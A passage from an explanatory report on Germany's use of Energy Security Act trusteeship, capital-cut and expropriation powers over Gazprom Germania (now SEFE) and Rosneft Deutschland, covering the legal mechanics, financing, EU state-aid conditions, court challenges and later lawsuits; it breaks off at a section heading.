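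An owner that wins in court could recover its votes in a company with new managers, amended articles and different contracts. A court normally annuls an unlawful act retroactively, which would remove the basis for everything the trustee had decided. Section 17(6) therefore allows the court to let those decisions stand. The drafters gave the example of shareholder resolutions and explained that outsiders must be able to rely on them. A bank that lent money to a company under trusteeship, for instance, should not discover two years later that nobody had validly approved the loan.

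The rules for expropriation are stricter. The former owner has two weeks from the publication of the ordinance to apply to the court. If the court finds the ordinance unlawful, it declares the ordinance invalid, but the transfer of the shares remains effective. The former owner then has one month to demand the shares back, and must repay any compensation it received. If nobody applied within the original two weeks, the former owner has no right to get the shares back. The court can issue an interim order to prevent severe and irreversible harm, but the order does not undo a transfer that has already taken place.

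Disputes about compensation for capital measures, asset transfers and expropriations go to a different court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) in Karlsruhe, which normally hears civil and criminal appeals. It too is the first and only court to hear these cases. An owner who disputes the compensation may therefore have to bring a separate case at the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig to challenge the lawfulness of the measure itself.

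### Objections to the new powers

The constitutional objection, which Rosneft raised, is that a trusteeship is in effect an expropriation. The drafters had tried to avoid this by leaving the owner its shares, and the Bundesverwaltungsgericht upheld the power to impose one in March 2023. The drafters' answer is convincing for a short trusteeship, after which the owner gets a working company back. It becomes less convincing with every extension, because an owner that cannot vote its shares for years has little practical use for them, and the act sets no date after which the state must pay compensation.

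Section 17b makes the drafters' original distinction between trusteeship and expropriation harder to maintain. In 2022 they had written that a trustee could not transfer assets for the common good, because this would be an expropriation. A year later Parliament allowed such transfers, though it provided for compensation, as the constitution requires for expropriations. The coalition noted in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiesicherungsgesetzes und des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* that costs would arise only if a transfer took place. But the state can now take a company's most valuable assets through an instruction from the trustee and an administrative act by the ministry, without the ordinance it needs to take the shares.

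Parliament spent more time on this later amendment than on the act that introduced trusteeship. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zusammenstellung der Stellungnahmen* (2023) shows that the energy committee was already collecting expert opinions on 24 March 2023, and the amending act followed three months later. Trusteeship had gone from bill to law in less than a month, with no change to the wording of section 17. The speed is understandable, because the April order was due to expire and Gazprom had cut off the company's gas supply before the act was in force. Still, Parliament spent little time on a power that the ministry has since used for years.

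The act can also influence companies that never receive an order. Oppenhoff advised energy companies to avoid even the appearance of a threat to supply, to contact the ministry early, and to consider agreeing on voluntary measures before the ministry imposed a trusteeship. This helps the ministry, which may get what it needs without taking over a company. But a company that gives way in such talks has no formal order to challenge in Leipzig.

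## June 2022 onwards: Gazprom Germania becomes the state-owned SEFE

### A second order and a large loan

On 17 June 2022 the economics ministry put Gazprom Germania under trusteeship again, this time under section 17 of the Energy Security Act. The new order replaced the one from April and ran until 15 December, according to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur)'s *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH*. The agency stayed on as trustee. The ministry did not have to act yet, because the April order had more than three months left.

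A loan probably explains the timing. On the same day, the company signed an agreement to borrow up to €9.8 billion from the state development bank KfW for up to six years. According to SEFE, KfW can call in the loan at 15 days' notice if the federal government loses control of the company, directly or indirectly. A bank lending on those terms would want a firmer legal basis for state control than an unfinished investment review. The ministry could renew an order under section 17 for as long as the danger to the energy supply lasted.

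The clause also made the trusteeship harder to undo. If a court had returned the voting rights to the old owner, that owner might have had about two weeks to replace the loan that paid for the company's gas.

On 20 June the company's new name, SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH, took effect in the commercial register. The agency chose the name to show the market that the group no longer depended on Gazprom. The agency also drew up a letter of comfort to reassure SEFE's banks, customers and suppliers.

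### Replacing the Russian gas

A Russian decree of 3 May had already barred Russian companies and residents from making new contracts with sanctioned companies or carrying out existing ones. On 11 May Russia listed the sanctioned companies, most of which belonged to the Gazprom Germania group. Russian companies stopped delivering gas and other services to them, but the group still owed gas to its own customers.

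It had to buy that gas elsewhere in a year of record prices. The spot price at the TTF, the Dutch trading hub that serves as Europe's benchmark, averaged €44.50 per megawatt-hour in 2021 and €122 in 2022, when it peaked above €300. At those averages, one terawatt-hour (a million megawatt-hours) cost €77.5 million more in 2022 than in 2021. The group could not simply pass the increase on to its customers, because it had agreed much lower prices with them. *The EC conditionally approves state aid to Uniper and SEFE* (2023), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, describes losses of millions of euros a day at SEFE and at Uniper, another large German importer of Russian gas.

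Some customers did not receive the gas they had contracted for. The Indian gas utility GAIL had a 20-year contract with Gazprom's trading arm for liquefied natural gas (LNG). In December 2023 it filed a $1.8 billion arbitration claim in London over missing shiploads, the Daily Pioneer reported. SEFE blamed the Russian sanctions and denied owing more than the limit set by the contract.

KfW raised its credit line by €2 billion to €11.8 billion on 6 September, and later by another €2 billion to €13.8 billion. The ministry announced the second increase in November, while SEFE dates it to December. That increase made up for a levy the government had dropped, which would have charged gas customers to help importers pay for replacement gas.

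### What the votes could not repair

Loans let SEFE pay its bills but increased its debt by the same amount. By November its losses exceeded its equity by more than €2 billion, according to OSW (2022). In Germany, directors may have to file for insolvency when a company's debts exceed its assets, even if it can still pay what is due.

The second problem was that it was still unclear who owned SEFE. The trusteeship had taken away the owner's votes but not the share itself, and the agency could not settle the question of ownership by replacing managers. In its statement on the nationalisation, the BMWK (2022) said that banks and business partners were ending their relationships with SEFE, or refusing to start new ones, because of the unclear ownership.

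The ministry feared the failure of Wingas, SEFE's large trading subsidiary. Its customers included municipal utilities, which would have had to find other gas at short notice, and some might have become insolvent too. The ministry attributed a fifth of the German gas market to Wingas alone. PwC's *State aid* reports that the European Commission put the whole group's share at only 14 per cent, but added that the group owned and operated 28 per cent of the gas storage serving the German market.

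A trustee at an AI developer could face the same difficulty. Holding the voting rights would not give the trustee money for salaries or data centre bills, and if customers and lenders left, the trustee would need another source of money even to keep the company's models safely stored.

### How the capital cut worked

SEFE (2022) announced on 14 November that its managers had applied to the federal government for help. On the same day, the ministry ordered capital measures under section 17a, which Parliament had added to the Energy Security Act the month before.

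The order first dissolved SEFE's reserves, about €1.03 billion at the end of October, and used them to reduce the accumulated loss. It then cut the share capital, which consisted of a single share, from €225.6 million to zero. Next, it raised the capital back to €225.6 million by creating a new share. Securing Energy for Europe Holding GmbH (SEEHG), a company the federal government had set up for this purpose, subscribed for the new share at its nominal value.

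Shareholders can normally take part in a capital increase. The order excluded this right because the old owner could otherwise have bought back into the company for €225.6 million.

To see why this removes an owner without any transfer of shares, suppose a smaller company has share capital of €100 million, reserves of €50 million and accumulated losses of €350 million. Its equity is then minus €200 million.

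| Step | What changes in the example | Equity in the example | Amount at SEFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves set against losses | Losses fall from €350 million to €300 million | –€200 million | about €1.03 billion |
| Share capital cut to zero | Losses fall to €200 million; the old share is worth nothing on paper | –€200 million | €225.6 million |
| State pays for a new share | €100 million in cash comes in | –€100 million | €225.6 million |
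| State gives up part of its loans | €300 million of debt disappears | +€200 million | €6.3 billion |

The first two steps do not improve the company's finances, but they matter because voting rights depend on the nominal value of the shares. An owner whose share has a nominal value of zero has no votes. After the third step the state has all the votes, although the old owner has not signed or sold anything.

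As in April, the ministry did not have to decide whether Palmary or a Gazprom company was the real shareholder, because the capital cut applied to the share regardless of who held it.

The capital cut changed the owner and prepared the rescue in a single administrative act. The ministry could have tried to expropriate the share instead, but that would have left the same shortfall in the company's balance sheet, and the state would have needed a further step to put capital in.

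The new share capital covered little more than a tenth of a gap of over €2 billion, so SEFE still needed the last step in the table. On 22 December the federal government bought €6.3 billion of KfW's claims against SEFE and passed them to SEEHG, which waived repayment the same day. SEFE had already received this money as a loan, and the waiver turned it into equity. The remaining credit line was €7.5 billion. The money came from the Economic Stabilisation Fund, a €200 billion federal fund that the government had reactivated during the energy crisis.

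The trusteeship ended at midnight on 15 December. The state no longer needed a trustee to exercise the votes, because it now held them as owner.

### The European Commission's conditions

EU law generally forbids governments to give individual companies aid that distorts competition unless the Commission approves it, so Germany needed approval for both parts of the rescue. The Commission cleared the €225.6 million of new share capital on 11 November and the €6.3 billion on 20 December, as Agence Europe's *€6.3 billion German support to recapitalise SEFE GmbH gets green light* reports. Both decisions rely on a treaty provision that permits aid during a serious disturbance in the economy.

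Some of the conditions required SEFE to give up its businesses in Switzerland, Romania, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Mexico, as well as SEFE Mobility, which ran filling stations. OSW noted that SEFE's representatives were officially satisfied, because the list left out its most important German assets, such as the gas storage sites. SEFE was still disposing of the listed businesses in 2025, when it sold several holdings, signed a contract to sell another and began liquidating others.

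SEFE faced other restrictions while it depended on state money. Until the end of 2026, or until the state has reduced its stake far enough, SEFE may not pay bonuses to its top managers, and it may buy stakes in other companies only if it shows that it cannot operate properly without them. It still made a large purchase in August 2024, when it acquired the rest of WIGA, whose subsidiaries run about 4,200 kilometres of long-distance gas pipelines in Germany.

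SEFE must also repay part of the aid when its finances allow. In March 2024 the Commission approved changes to Germany's commitments, according to a press text republished by IEU Monitoring (2024).

The most important condition is that the federal government must reduce its stake to no more than 25 per cent plus one share by the end of 2028. With a stake of that size, it could no longer run the company alone but could still block changes to the articles of association, which need three quarters of the votes cast.

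The Commission's condition is stricter than the duty in the Energy Security Act because it has a deadline and the Act's duty does not. Germany accepted the condition in return for permission to pay the aid. It is the strongest outside pressure to return the company to private owners, and it exists only because of the aid, so a state that took over a profitable company might never face it.

### What the former owner was offered

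When the ministry announced the capital cut, it promised compensation based on the market value of the SEFE shares, but named no sum.

Six months later the government was still working out the compensation. In a letter of 10 May 2023, the BMWK (2023) refused a freedom of information request for government papers on the takeover that mentioned either of two investment treaties, the Energy Charter Treaty and West Germany's treaty with the Soviet Union. It argued that the papers contained company data and expert opinions from which readers could estimate the compensation, and that Russia might use them to undermine future German measures.

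The letter confirms that officials had considered treaty claims, which Tietje had warned about in April 2022. The ministry still had to set and publish the amount, and it does not appear to have done so since.

Any compensation for the old owner may be small, or nothing. A buyer in November 2022 would have had little reason to pay for shares in a company whose losses exceeded its equity by more than €2 billion, and in an ordinary insolvency the shareholders would probably have lost everything. The old owner could argue that accounting losses do not determine market value, since the group also had storage sites and pipeline stakes that would outlast the crisis. SEFE's later profits would be a weaker argument, because SEFE earned them after the state had put in €6.3 billion.

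Any claimant would also have to prove that it had owned the share. The ministry described the ownership as obscure, but the European Commission's *Commission approves €225.6 million German measure to support energy company SEFE GmbH* (2022) named Gazprom export as the shareholder that Germany was replacing. Even with that proof, a foreign owner may not be entitled to compensation under the act.

Gazprom regards the takeover as a seizure. When Uniper sought €14.3 billion from Gazprom export in a Stockholm arbitration, Gazprom argued before a Russian court that it could not expect a fair hearing in Stockholm, partly because Germany had taken its assets in Gazprom Germania without compensation (KKP Law, *Commercial Court of Saint Petersburg grants antiarbitration injunction and imposes penalty*).

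### Lawsuits between Gazprom and SEFE

Nobody challenged the November order in Germany before the deadline for legal action, and the Federal Network Agency then declared the nationalisation complete. Rosneft, by contrast, challenged the trusteeship over its German business in the Federal Administrative Court.

According to the available reporting, Gazprom has not explained its silence, but a lawsuit would have been awkward because it had given up its participation in the company in March 2022. It would have had to either argue that it still owned the share or leave Palmary to contest the capital reduction.

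The disputes that reached the courts are about contracts between Gazprom export and SEFE's subsidiaries. SEFE Marketing & Trading, the group's British trading company, had started an arbitration against Gazprom export under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Gazprom export sued in the commercial court in St Petersburg on 31 March 2026, according to TASS's *Gazprom Export files lawsuit in Russian court against former Gazprom UK subsidiary*. On 8 June the court ordered SEFE Marketing & Trading to stop the arbitration or pay Gazprom export more than €601 million. The arbitration is in Geneva and the ruling was open to appeal, according to *Суд Петербурга запретил SEFE судиться с «Газпром экспортом» в Женеве* in the Russian daily Kommersant.

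The court took an approach that Russian judges have used many times. Wolters Kluwer's *Search for Justice in an Imperfect World* explains that Article 248.1 of Russia's code for commercial cases lets Russian parties sue foreign opponents at home, even if their contract validly requires arbitration elsewhere. The judges reason that sanctions make it too hard for Russian companies to defend themselves abroad. The same court has issued such bans against Uniper, Austria's OMV, France's Engie and several other energy companies, according to bne IntelliNews' *Gazprom Export sues former German trading subsidiary SEFE in Russian court* (2026).

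The court set OMV's penalty at the €32 million OMV was claiming, as Vindobona's *Austria's OMV Loses to Gazprom in Russian Court of Appeal* reports, and Uniper's at the €14.3 billion Uniper was claiming. If the court did the same here, SEFE Marketing & Trading is claiming about €601 million. The ban matters most if SEFE has assets in Russia or in a country whose courts would enforce a Russian judgment.

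In November 2026 Gazprom export sued another subsidiary, SEFE Energy GmbH, in the same court. A legal database lists the case as one about performing supply contracts, according to Interfax's *"Газпром экспорт" подал в суд РФ иск к SEFE об исполнении обязательств*. The court accepted the claim and set a hearing for 21 January 2027, but by 26 November it had not published Gazprom export's demands, according to the news agency Prime's *Суд 21 января рассмотрит иск "Газпром экспорта" к SEFE Energy* (2026).

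Both of these Russian cases are against SEFE companies, not the German state. Nationalisation replaced the shareholder, but SEFE's subsidiaries are still the legal persons that signed the old contracts, and the disputes stayed with them under state ownership.

### SEFE in 2026

SEFE appears to have recovered financially. It lost €187 million in 2023, then earned €637 million in 2024 and €289 million in 2025, according to SEFE's *SEEHG Management Report 2025*. Its equity was €5.9 billion at the end of 2025. It has not used the KfW credit line since April 2023. It cut the line from €7.5 billion to €2.5 billion in 2025 and planned to replace the rest with private bank loans in 2026. It expected a moderately lower profit in 2026, partly because narrow gaps between summer and winter gas prices make storage less lucrative.

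SEFE has begun to repay the state. It made a first repayment of €275 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Germany Earned €275 Million From Shareholding in Former Unit of Gazprom* (2024), and paid €434 million in 2025. SEFE (2026) announced that a further payment of just under €300 million on 19 May 2026 brought the total to nearly €1 billion. That is less than a sixth of the €6.3 billion in loans that the state gave up.

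The federal government still owns all of SEFE. The chief executive is still Egbert Laege, whom the trustee brought in four days after the April 2022 order. In April 2026 he told the Financial Times that SEFE planned to raise €1.5 billion to €2 billion by issuing new shares, as a first step towards privatisation. He said the government might later sell shares or list the company on a stock exchange. Ivan Lapshin summarised the interview for the business site Oninvest.

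A capital increase would therefore dilute the state's stake, through the same mechanism that earlier gave it control. But it would not bring the stake down to the Commission's limit, which is slightly more than one quarter from the end of 2028. If investors paid book value, €2 billion would buy them about a quarter of the company and leave the government with about three quarters.

The government and its advisers have also spent months examining a merger of SEFE with Uniper, which the state nationalised in the same crisis. By May 2026 they had started to sell Uniper, and observers expected a similar process for SEFE, according to Energy Connects' *Berlin Kicks Off Uniper Sale as It Eyes Utility Mega-Deal*.

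SEFE now buys much of its gas as LNG. It handled 173 cargoes in 2025, up from 132 in 2024. The 2025 cargoes contained about 180 terawatt-hours. Its long-term suppliers include the American companies Venture Global and ConocoPhillips, Oman LNG, and ADNOC of Abu Dhabi. It also buys gas by pipeline. SEFE supplies customers with more than 200 terawatt-hours of gas and power a year.

SEFE still got some of its gas from Russia after Germany took the company from Gazprom, under a contract for LNG from Yamal in the Russian Arctic. In a Bundestag paper asking about Europe's continuing imports from Russia, members of parliament called SEFE's conduct especially problematic. In late 2025 the economics ministry said SEFE should end the Yamal contract by invoking force majeure, a legal excuse for events outside a party's control, because the EU had decided to ban Russian LNG from January 2027.

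## March to December 2022: the decision to take control of Rosneft Deutschland

The ministry took control of Gazprom Germania three days after the company's owner announced that it was leaving. The ministry took almost six months to do the same with Rosneft's two German companies, although officials had discussed a trusteeship since March. The reasons for the delay are known in detail because Rosneft later sued. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht examined the ministry's file and questioned witnesses, including two of the companies' managing directors. Its judgment of March 2023 set out what the ministry had known and when.

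### The plea for help and the letter of comfort

On 23 March 2022 Rosneft Deutschland's managers asked the ministry for help. Their main bank had stopped crediting customers' payments to the company's account, and other important partners were refusing to work with it or had announced that they would stop. The managers warned that the company could become insolvent unless the ministry spoke to these partners. The company still had oil, customers and plenty of cash, but it could not rely on receiving its customers' payments.

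EU sanctions did not require the bank to do this. Lawyers call it overcompliance when a company refuses more business than sanctions law requires. This can make sense for a bank, because it risks penalties if it carries out a forbidden payment but may lose only one customer if it refuses a lawful one.

The ministry sent a letter of comfort the next day. It explained that EU sanctions did not cover the German subsidiaries of sanctioned Russian companies and stressed how important Rosneft's subsidiaries were for the energy supply. Three witnesses agreed that the problems eased after the letter.

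Rosneft Deutschland's payment problems were getting worse again by mid-July at the latest. That month the company ordered payment of a freight charge through two banks at once, but the recipient's bank in Switzerland held the money for compliance checks. The late payment delayed the unloading of an oil tanker. According to the company's finance director, the bank did not credit the money until mid-August.

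On 26 July the companies asked the ministry for a second letter, partly because business partners had questions about the EU's newer sanctions. The ministry refused because of how recipients had reacted to the first one. Partners were avoiding the companies mainly because Rosneft controlled them, and a letter explaining the law could not change that.

### Trusteeship or expropriation

Officials had started looking for stronger measures as soon as they sent the first letter. In a memo of 25 March and a draft options paper of 29 March, they considered a trusteeship as an alternative to expropriating the companies or waiting for them to become insolvent. Parliament had not yet added trusteeship or expropriation to the Energy Security Act, and the order over Gazprom Germania was still a few days away.

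The options paper described the purpose of a trusteeship as *sanktionsrechtliche Entmakelung*, which roughly means removing the taint of sanctions. The trusteeship was meant to bring back banks and suppliers by having a German public body, rather than Rosneft, instruct the managers.

A second problem arose at the end of May, when the EU agreed to ban Russian oil that arrived by ship and Germany declared that it would also give up Russian pipeline oil from the following year. The PCK refinery at Schwedt depended on the pipeline oil. The ministry did not yet know whether the EU or Germany would turn the declaration into binding law.

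On 29 June officials recommended ordering a trusteeship soon. They regarded overcompliance as the immediate danger, but they also had to consider where the Schwedt refinery would get its oil if Russian deliveries stopped. Oil could come through the Polish port of Gdansk, but Poland refused to supply the refinery that way as long as Rosneft owned part of it, even indirectly. Because a trusteeship would leave Rosneft's ownership in place, Poland's refusal was an argument for expropriation.

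The officials still preferred a trusteeship. They estimated that Gdansk could provide only about 4 per cent of the deliverable oil and thought they could replace that amount. They expected Russia to react more strongly to an expropriation. They also hoped to fill the refinery with oil from Kazakhstan, which Russia would have to let through its pipelines. Russia would have an economic interest in doing so as long as Rosneft still had a share in the refinery to lose.

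The ministry also considered narrower measures. It concluded that it could not legally place the pipeline from Rostock to Schwedt alone under trusteeship. It could have taken control of the company that runs the Schwedt refinery, but this would not have protected Rosneft Deutschland's stakes in other refineries or solved its problems with banks.

### Waiting for Nord Stream 1

The ministry waited another eleven weeks before acting on the June recommendation. The chancellor had instructed it not to order a trusteeship until it was clear how far gas deliveries through Nord Stream 1 would resume. The pipeline carried Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea, and deliveries had been falling since mid-June. The court did not give a date for the instruction, but the notes that mention it are in the ministry's file between papers dated 15 and 26 July.

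The court also did not explain the chancellor's reasons. He probably did not want to give Russia a reason to keep the gas switched off. If so, the government accepted a longer risk to the oil supply to protect the gas supply. Section 17 allows this kind of delay because it permits the ministry to order a trusteeship but does not require it to.

The meeting on 26 July made officials more suspicious. Rosneft Deutschland's new managing director wanted to keep buying Russian crude after the end of the year, and the ministry had information that he was especially close to the leadership in Moscow. He later testified that he had asked for a transition of five or six months to limit the company's losses. The company also warned the ministry that Russia was likely to retaliate against a trusteeship.

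They also discussed the pipeline from Rostock, which could carry oil arriving by ship to Schwedt but was too small to supply the refinery fully. Enlarging it would cost about €400 million and take two to three years. The managing director said that Rosneft would not oppose the work if the federal government paid for all of it. He was willing to contribute about €15 million for preparations without consulting Moscow.

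He also suspected that Rosneft would lose interest in Schwedt without Russian oil, because it saw the refinery and the Druzhba pipeline as a package. Even without a hostile plan, Rosneft had little reason to pay for a pipeline that would help the refinery buy crude from someone else, because it earned money by selling the refinery its own.

In early August, deliveries stopped for about a week on the southern branch of the Druzhba pipeline, which supplies Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Schwedt is on the northern branch, which kept running. On 11 August the ministry asked the company to monitor and fill the refineries' storage tanks.

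### Warnings about the companies' cash

In mid-August the ministry began receiving confidential warnings from inside the companies. According to an email of 15 August, the shareholders were trying to withdraw large sums by having the companies pay for oil far in advance. Employees had also received three months' salary at once and heard they would get no further payments during that time.

Four days later the Russian parent emailed Rosneft Deutschland, asking it to change when it paid for crude. Under the existing contract, the company paid on the 15th of the month after delivery. The parent now wanted payment for the whole month in the middle of that month, so the company would pay for about two weeks of oil before receiving it. The email linked this request to an uninterrupted supply of crude. The court read this as a threat to stop deliveries, but an official who testified about the ministry's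 decision hardly saw it as one, even when the court showed him the passage.

By 29 August the ministry had reports that the parent expected advances for up to six months. At about €300 million a month, six months of advances would have taken €1.8 billion, all of Rosneft Deutschland's cash.

Advance payments would also have made it easier for Rosneft to stop deliveries. If the oil does not arrive, a company that has already paid for six months of it has to try to get its money back from a supplier in Russia, while a company that pays after delivery can keep its money.

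The evidence in court supported only some of these warnings. Managers had discussed several ways of sending money to the parent in August, including an early distribution of profits. The parent had also pressed for faster payment and asked about prepayments, which the managers refused for tax reasons. But the report about long-term advances stemmed from a proposal by an East Asian company, which wanted advance payment for five of eight agreed deliveries. The finance director had asked what Rosneft Deutschland would gain from that.

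The court also concluded that the company had paid salaries early because its main bank, which handled the payroll, planned to end the relationship at the end of 2022. The dates do not quite fit, since the ministry heard about the salaries in mid-August and the managers said the bank had given notice in late August or early September. The bank may have hinted at its plans earlier.

The ministry could have asked the companies whether the reports were true, but it feared that this would prompt Rosneft to withdraw the money at once. The managers had refused the most harmful requests so far, but they were still bound by the shareholders' instructions. The new managing director did not expect the parent company to act against its own subsidiaries. After its experience with Gazprom Germania, the ministry was less confident than he was, and it would have had little chance of recovering the money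 if Rosneft did withdraw it.

### Banks and insurers in September

Nord Stream 1 stopped completely on 31 August, which answered the chancellor's question. The court nevertheless regarded the warnings from inside the companies as the trigger for the order. On 1 September, officials wrote a memo explaining why the ministry should not hear the owners before issuing the order.

By then the companies had only two main banks left. The bank that had given notice still transferred wages and social security contributions, but only because the law required it to. The other had successfully tested the payroll but had not agreed to take it over, and it had cancelled a €100 million credit line. So although the companies had more than €1 billion in cash, no bank had agreed to pay their employees from January. They also needed bank guarantees for the association that holds Germany's oil reserves, and could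 get them only indirectly, through a third bank in Luxembourg.

On 6 September the ministry learned from another confidential email that an industrial insurer no longer wanted to insure the Schwedt refinery, for compliance reasons. The official testified that his staff had told him this was the liability insurance, and that the refinery's managers would resign immediately if they lost it. Without it, they would have run a considerable risk of being personally liable. Neither of Rosneft Deutschland's two managing directors could confirm the cancellation, but the court believed the official.

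The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz listed further refusals in the reasons for its order. Several large IT companies had stopped working with Rosneft's subsidiaries or said they would. The subsidiaries could no longer insure themselves against customers failing to pay, spare parts were hard to get, and their auditor had refused to examine the annual accounts. OSW (2022) noted four days after the order that the problems mainly concerned finance, IT, insurance and other services. The refineries could not operate for long without these firms, even though none of them supplied crude oil.

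Overcompliance also harmed companies that had nothing to do with Russia. At the Bayernoil refinery in Bavaria, haulage firms and banks were so reluctant to work with Rosneft Deutschland that it could not remove its finished products from storage. The tanks filled up, and the refinery had to reduce production for its other owners too.

The company's managers thought the situation was less severe. The finance director thought the payment problems had not significantly affected the business. The new managing director considered them serious but not critical, and told the court that he would see a "red light" only when a problem had no promising solution. A manager can reasonably wait that long, but a ministry responsible for fuel and heating has to act earlier, because taking control after the refinery had shut down would have been too late to prevent a shortage.

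### The order of 14 September

The ministry signed the order on 14 September and published it two days later, on a Friday, when it took effect. It had six points:

| Point | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Federal Network Agency becomes trustee for all voting rights in both companies until 15 March 2023 |
| 2 | The shareholders may not vote |
| 3 | The voting rights pass to the agency, which may dismiss, appoint and instruct the managing directors |
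| 4 | The managing directors need the agency's consent to manage or dispose of company assets |
| 5 | Rosneft Deutschland pays the costs of its trusteeship, in advance if the agency asks |
| 6 | RN Refining & Marketing does the same for its own |

The first four points closely follow the April order over Gazprom Germania. The main difference is the justification. The ministry relied on the behaviour of banks and suppliers and on the risk that Russia would stop delivering oil. It did not accuse Rosneft of breaking investment rules, and it did not mention the suspected withdrawal of cash in its published reasons.

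The ministry expected business partners to regain confidence and employees to stop leaving. It also argued that Rosneft had an economic interest in selling Russian crude and would not agree to switch suppliers or make the necessary investments. The ministry thought Schwedt could switch to other oil within six months under a trustee. This was optimistic, since the larger pipeline would take at least two years, but the ministry planned to combine oil from Rostock, Gdansk and other sources.

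The ministry did not think other refineries could fully replace Schwedt if it failed. Rail lines were busy, tank wagons were scarce across Europe, and low water was restricting river transport. The refinery at Leuna, which also supplies eastern Germany, was expected to run at only about 75 per cent of capacity the following year. The ministry feared shortages of fuel for cars and aircraft, and of bitumen for road building.

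After 10 October, EU rules would also bar public authorities from having contracts with the two companies if their Russian shareholders still had decisive influence over them.

On the day of publication, the federal government and the state of Brandenburg defended the trusteeship in the *Gemeinsame Erklärung zur Zukunft des Standorts Schwedt* (Land Brandenburg, 2022), citing new disruptions every day in the refinery's dealings with partners and customers. Rosneft said the decision was no surprise, and the ministry had discussed a trusteeship with the companies in July. Secrecy could still be useful, because Rosneft did not know when the order would come and needed the date to move the money in time.

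### New managers and a new letter

The agency appointed Christoph Morgen, a lawyer and crisis manager, as chief executive of both companies on the first day (Bundesnetzagentur, 2022). It moved faster than at Gazprom Germania, where the old managing director had stayed for nine weeks.

Morgen's appointment was temporary. On 21 September the Bundesnetzagentur (2022) appointed Johannes Bremer, who had long been a manager in the oil business and knew the two companies' circumstances. Morgen then concentrated on setting up the structures through which the agency would control the companies, before handing over to Bremer. Replacing the owner's managers in an emergency was easier than finding permanent ones. The companies had two chief executives before the order, but the Bundesnetzagentur (2023) did not appoint a second one alongside Bremer until August 2023, after a search of several months.

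The Bundesnetzagentur also issued a letter of comfort, *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und der RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2022). The ministry had refused in July to write another such letter, but the agency could now assure banks that Rosneft no longer had authority to give instructions. The agency was also developing procedures to ensure that the companies paid what they owed.

It is less clear how well the letter worked. The Bundesregierung's *Energiesicherheit im Osten Deutschlands* (2022) explained the order to the Bundestag in November. It listed the earlier refusals by banks and suppliers but did not name any bank or supplier that had returned. The agency issued another letter in 2023, which suggests that some partners still needed reassurance.

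The trusteeship more clearly protected the companies' cash. From 16 September, Rosneft could no longer order the managers to pay it in advance, and they would have needed the agency's consent to do so voluntarily.

Russia did not cut off the oil in response, although the company had warned of retaliation. In November the German government said it had no indication that Russia would stop deliveries, and Schwedt was still receiving crude through the Druzhba pipeline. The June paper had predicted a milder reaction to a trusteeship than to an expropriation. The uninterrupted deliveries are consistent with that prediction but do not prove it, because Russia might also have kept selling oil after an expropriation.

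### The search for other crude

Control of Rosneft Deutschland was not enough to replace the Russian oil. The pipeline from Rostock could carry about 5 to 6.8 million tonnes a year, well below the refinery's 2021 output. The ministry had estimated in an internal paper that the pipeline would barely cover the minimum the refinery needed to operate safely, and might fall slightly short. In November the government told the Bundestag more confidently that, according to experts, the pipeline could supply this minimum.

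The planned expansion would raise the pipeline's capacity to about 9 million tonnes. By November, PCK, which owns the pipeline, had engineers' studies of several options, but the evaluation was unfinished. The federal government intended to pay for the work but still needed money in the 2023 budget and approval from the European Commission. The trusteeship had removed Rosneft's influence over the project, but it could not speed up the engineering or the approval of state aid.

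Schwedt's consortium agreement requires the refinery's owners to agree unanimously on many decisions. When the ministry issued the order, it did not know that these included how to finance the pipeline. If the owners could not agree, one of them could carry out an expansion costing more than €50 million, but it had to pay for all of it. The agency could therefore use the votes in Rosneft's subsidiaries to block decisions at Schwedt, but not to make the other owners pay for the pipeline.

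The second source was Gdansk, from which the government hoped to get 2 to 3 million tonnes a year. Rosneft Deutschland, Shell and Eni each negotiated their own supplies with the Polish port and pipeline operators, while the German government supported the talks politically. It also supported talks about Kazakh oil but gave the Bundestag no details of their progress.

Poland had insisted that the Russian shareholders leave the companies altogether, but it welcomed the trusteeship. In December it promised deliveries from January 2023 that would allow the refinery to run at 70 per cent of capacity. An economics ministry state secretary announced the promise, according to a Reuters report in the Ost-Ausschuss der Deutschen Wirtschaft's *OA-Update Sanktionen* (2022). When officials chose a trusteeship in June, they were prepared to do without Polish help, but they got a promise of it without expropriating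 Rosneft.

### The instruction of 15 December

On 15 December the agency instructed the two companies to stop buying Russian crude from the new year. The EU's import ban covered oil arriving by ship, but Germany had only voluntarily promised to give up pipeline oil. The agency made that promise binding on Rosneft's subsidiaries by using a shareholder's right to instruct managers.

An official had raised this possibility before the order, writing in a note of 5 August that a trustee could tell Rosneft Deutschland to stop buying Russian oil. The official wanted the company to start switching to Kazakh crude immediately, because supply contracts took several months to arrange. Rosneft later argued that the trusteeship amounted to an import ban without a legal basis, but the court rejected this argument.

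The formal instruction gave the companies only about two weeks, although their own lawyers had said in June that buying oil required at least three months' preparation. The court thought the agency had probably waited to see whether new rules would come and how the search for other oil went. The companies could build on the cargoes that Schwedt's owners were already bringing in through Rostock every month.

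The switch was likely to cost money, too. In November Russian Urals crude was on average about $20 a barrel cheaper than Brent, the international benchmark. A profit-seeking shareholder would have had good reason to keep buying Urals for as long as the law allowed. The trustee had to put the energy supply first, and the government no longer considered Russian deliveries reliable.

Germany stopped taking Russian crude through the Druzhba pipeline on 1 January 2023, according to the Ost-Ausschuss der Deutschen Wirtschaft's *OA-Update Sanktionen* (2023). The agency had changed suppliers in three and a half months, when the ministry had expected it to take six. But the refinery started the year with a promise of 70 per cent utilisation, and the larger pipeline from Rostock was still years away.

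## October 2022 to November 2024: Rosneft's challenge in the German courts

Rosneft sued over the trusteeship on 13 October 2022, four weeks after it began. Five judges of the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) in Leipzig heard the case on 22 February and from 7 to 9 March 2023. The court dismissed it on 14 March (file number 8 A 2.22), one day before the six-month order was due to expire, so even a win would have restored Rosneft's voting rights for only one day of the order's term.

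### Who could sue

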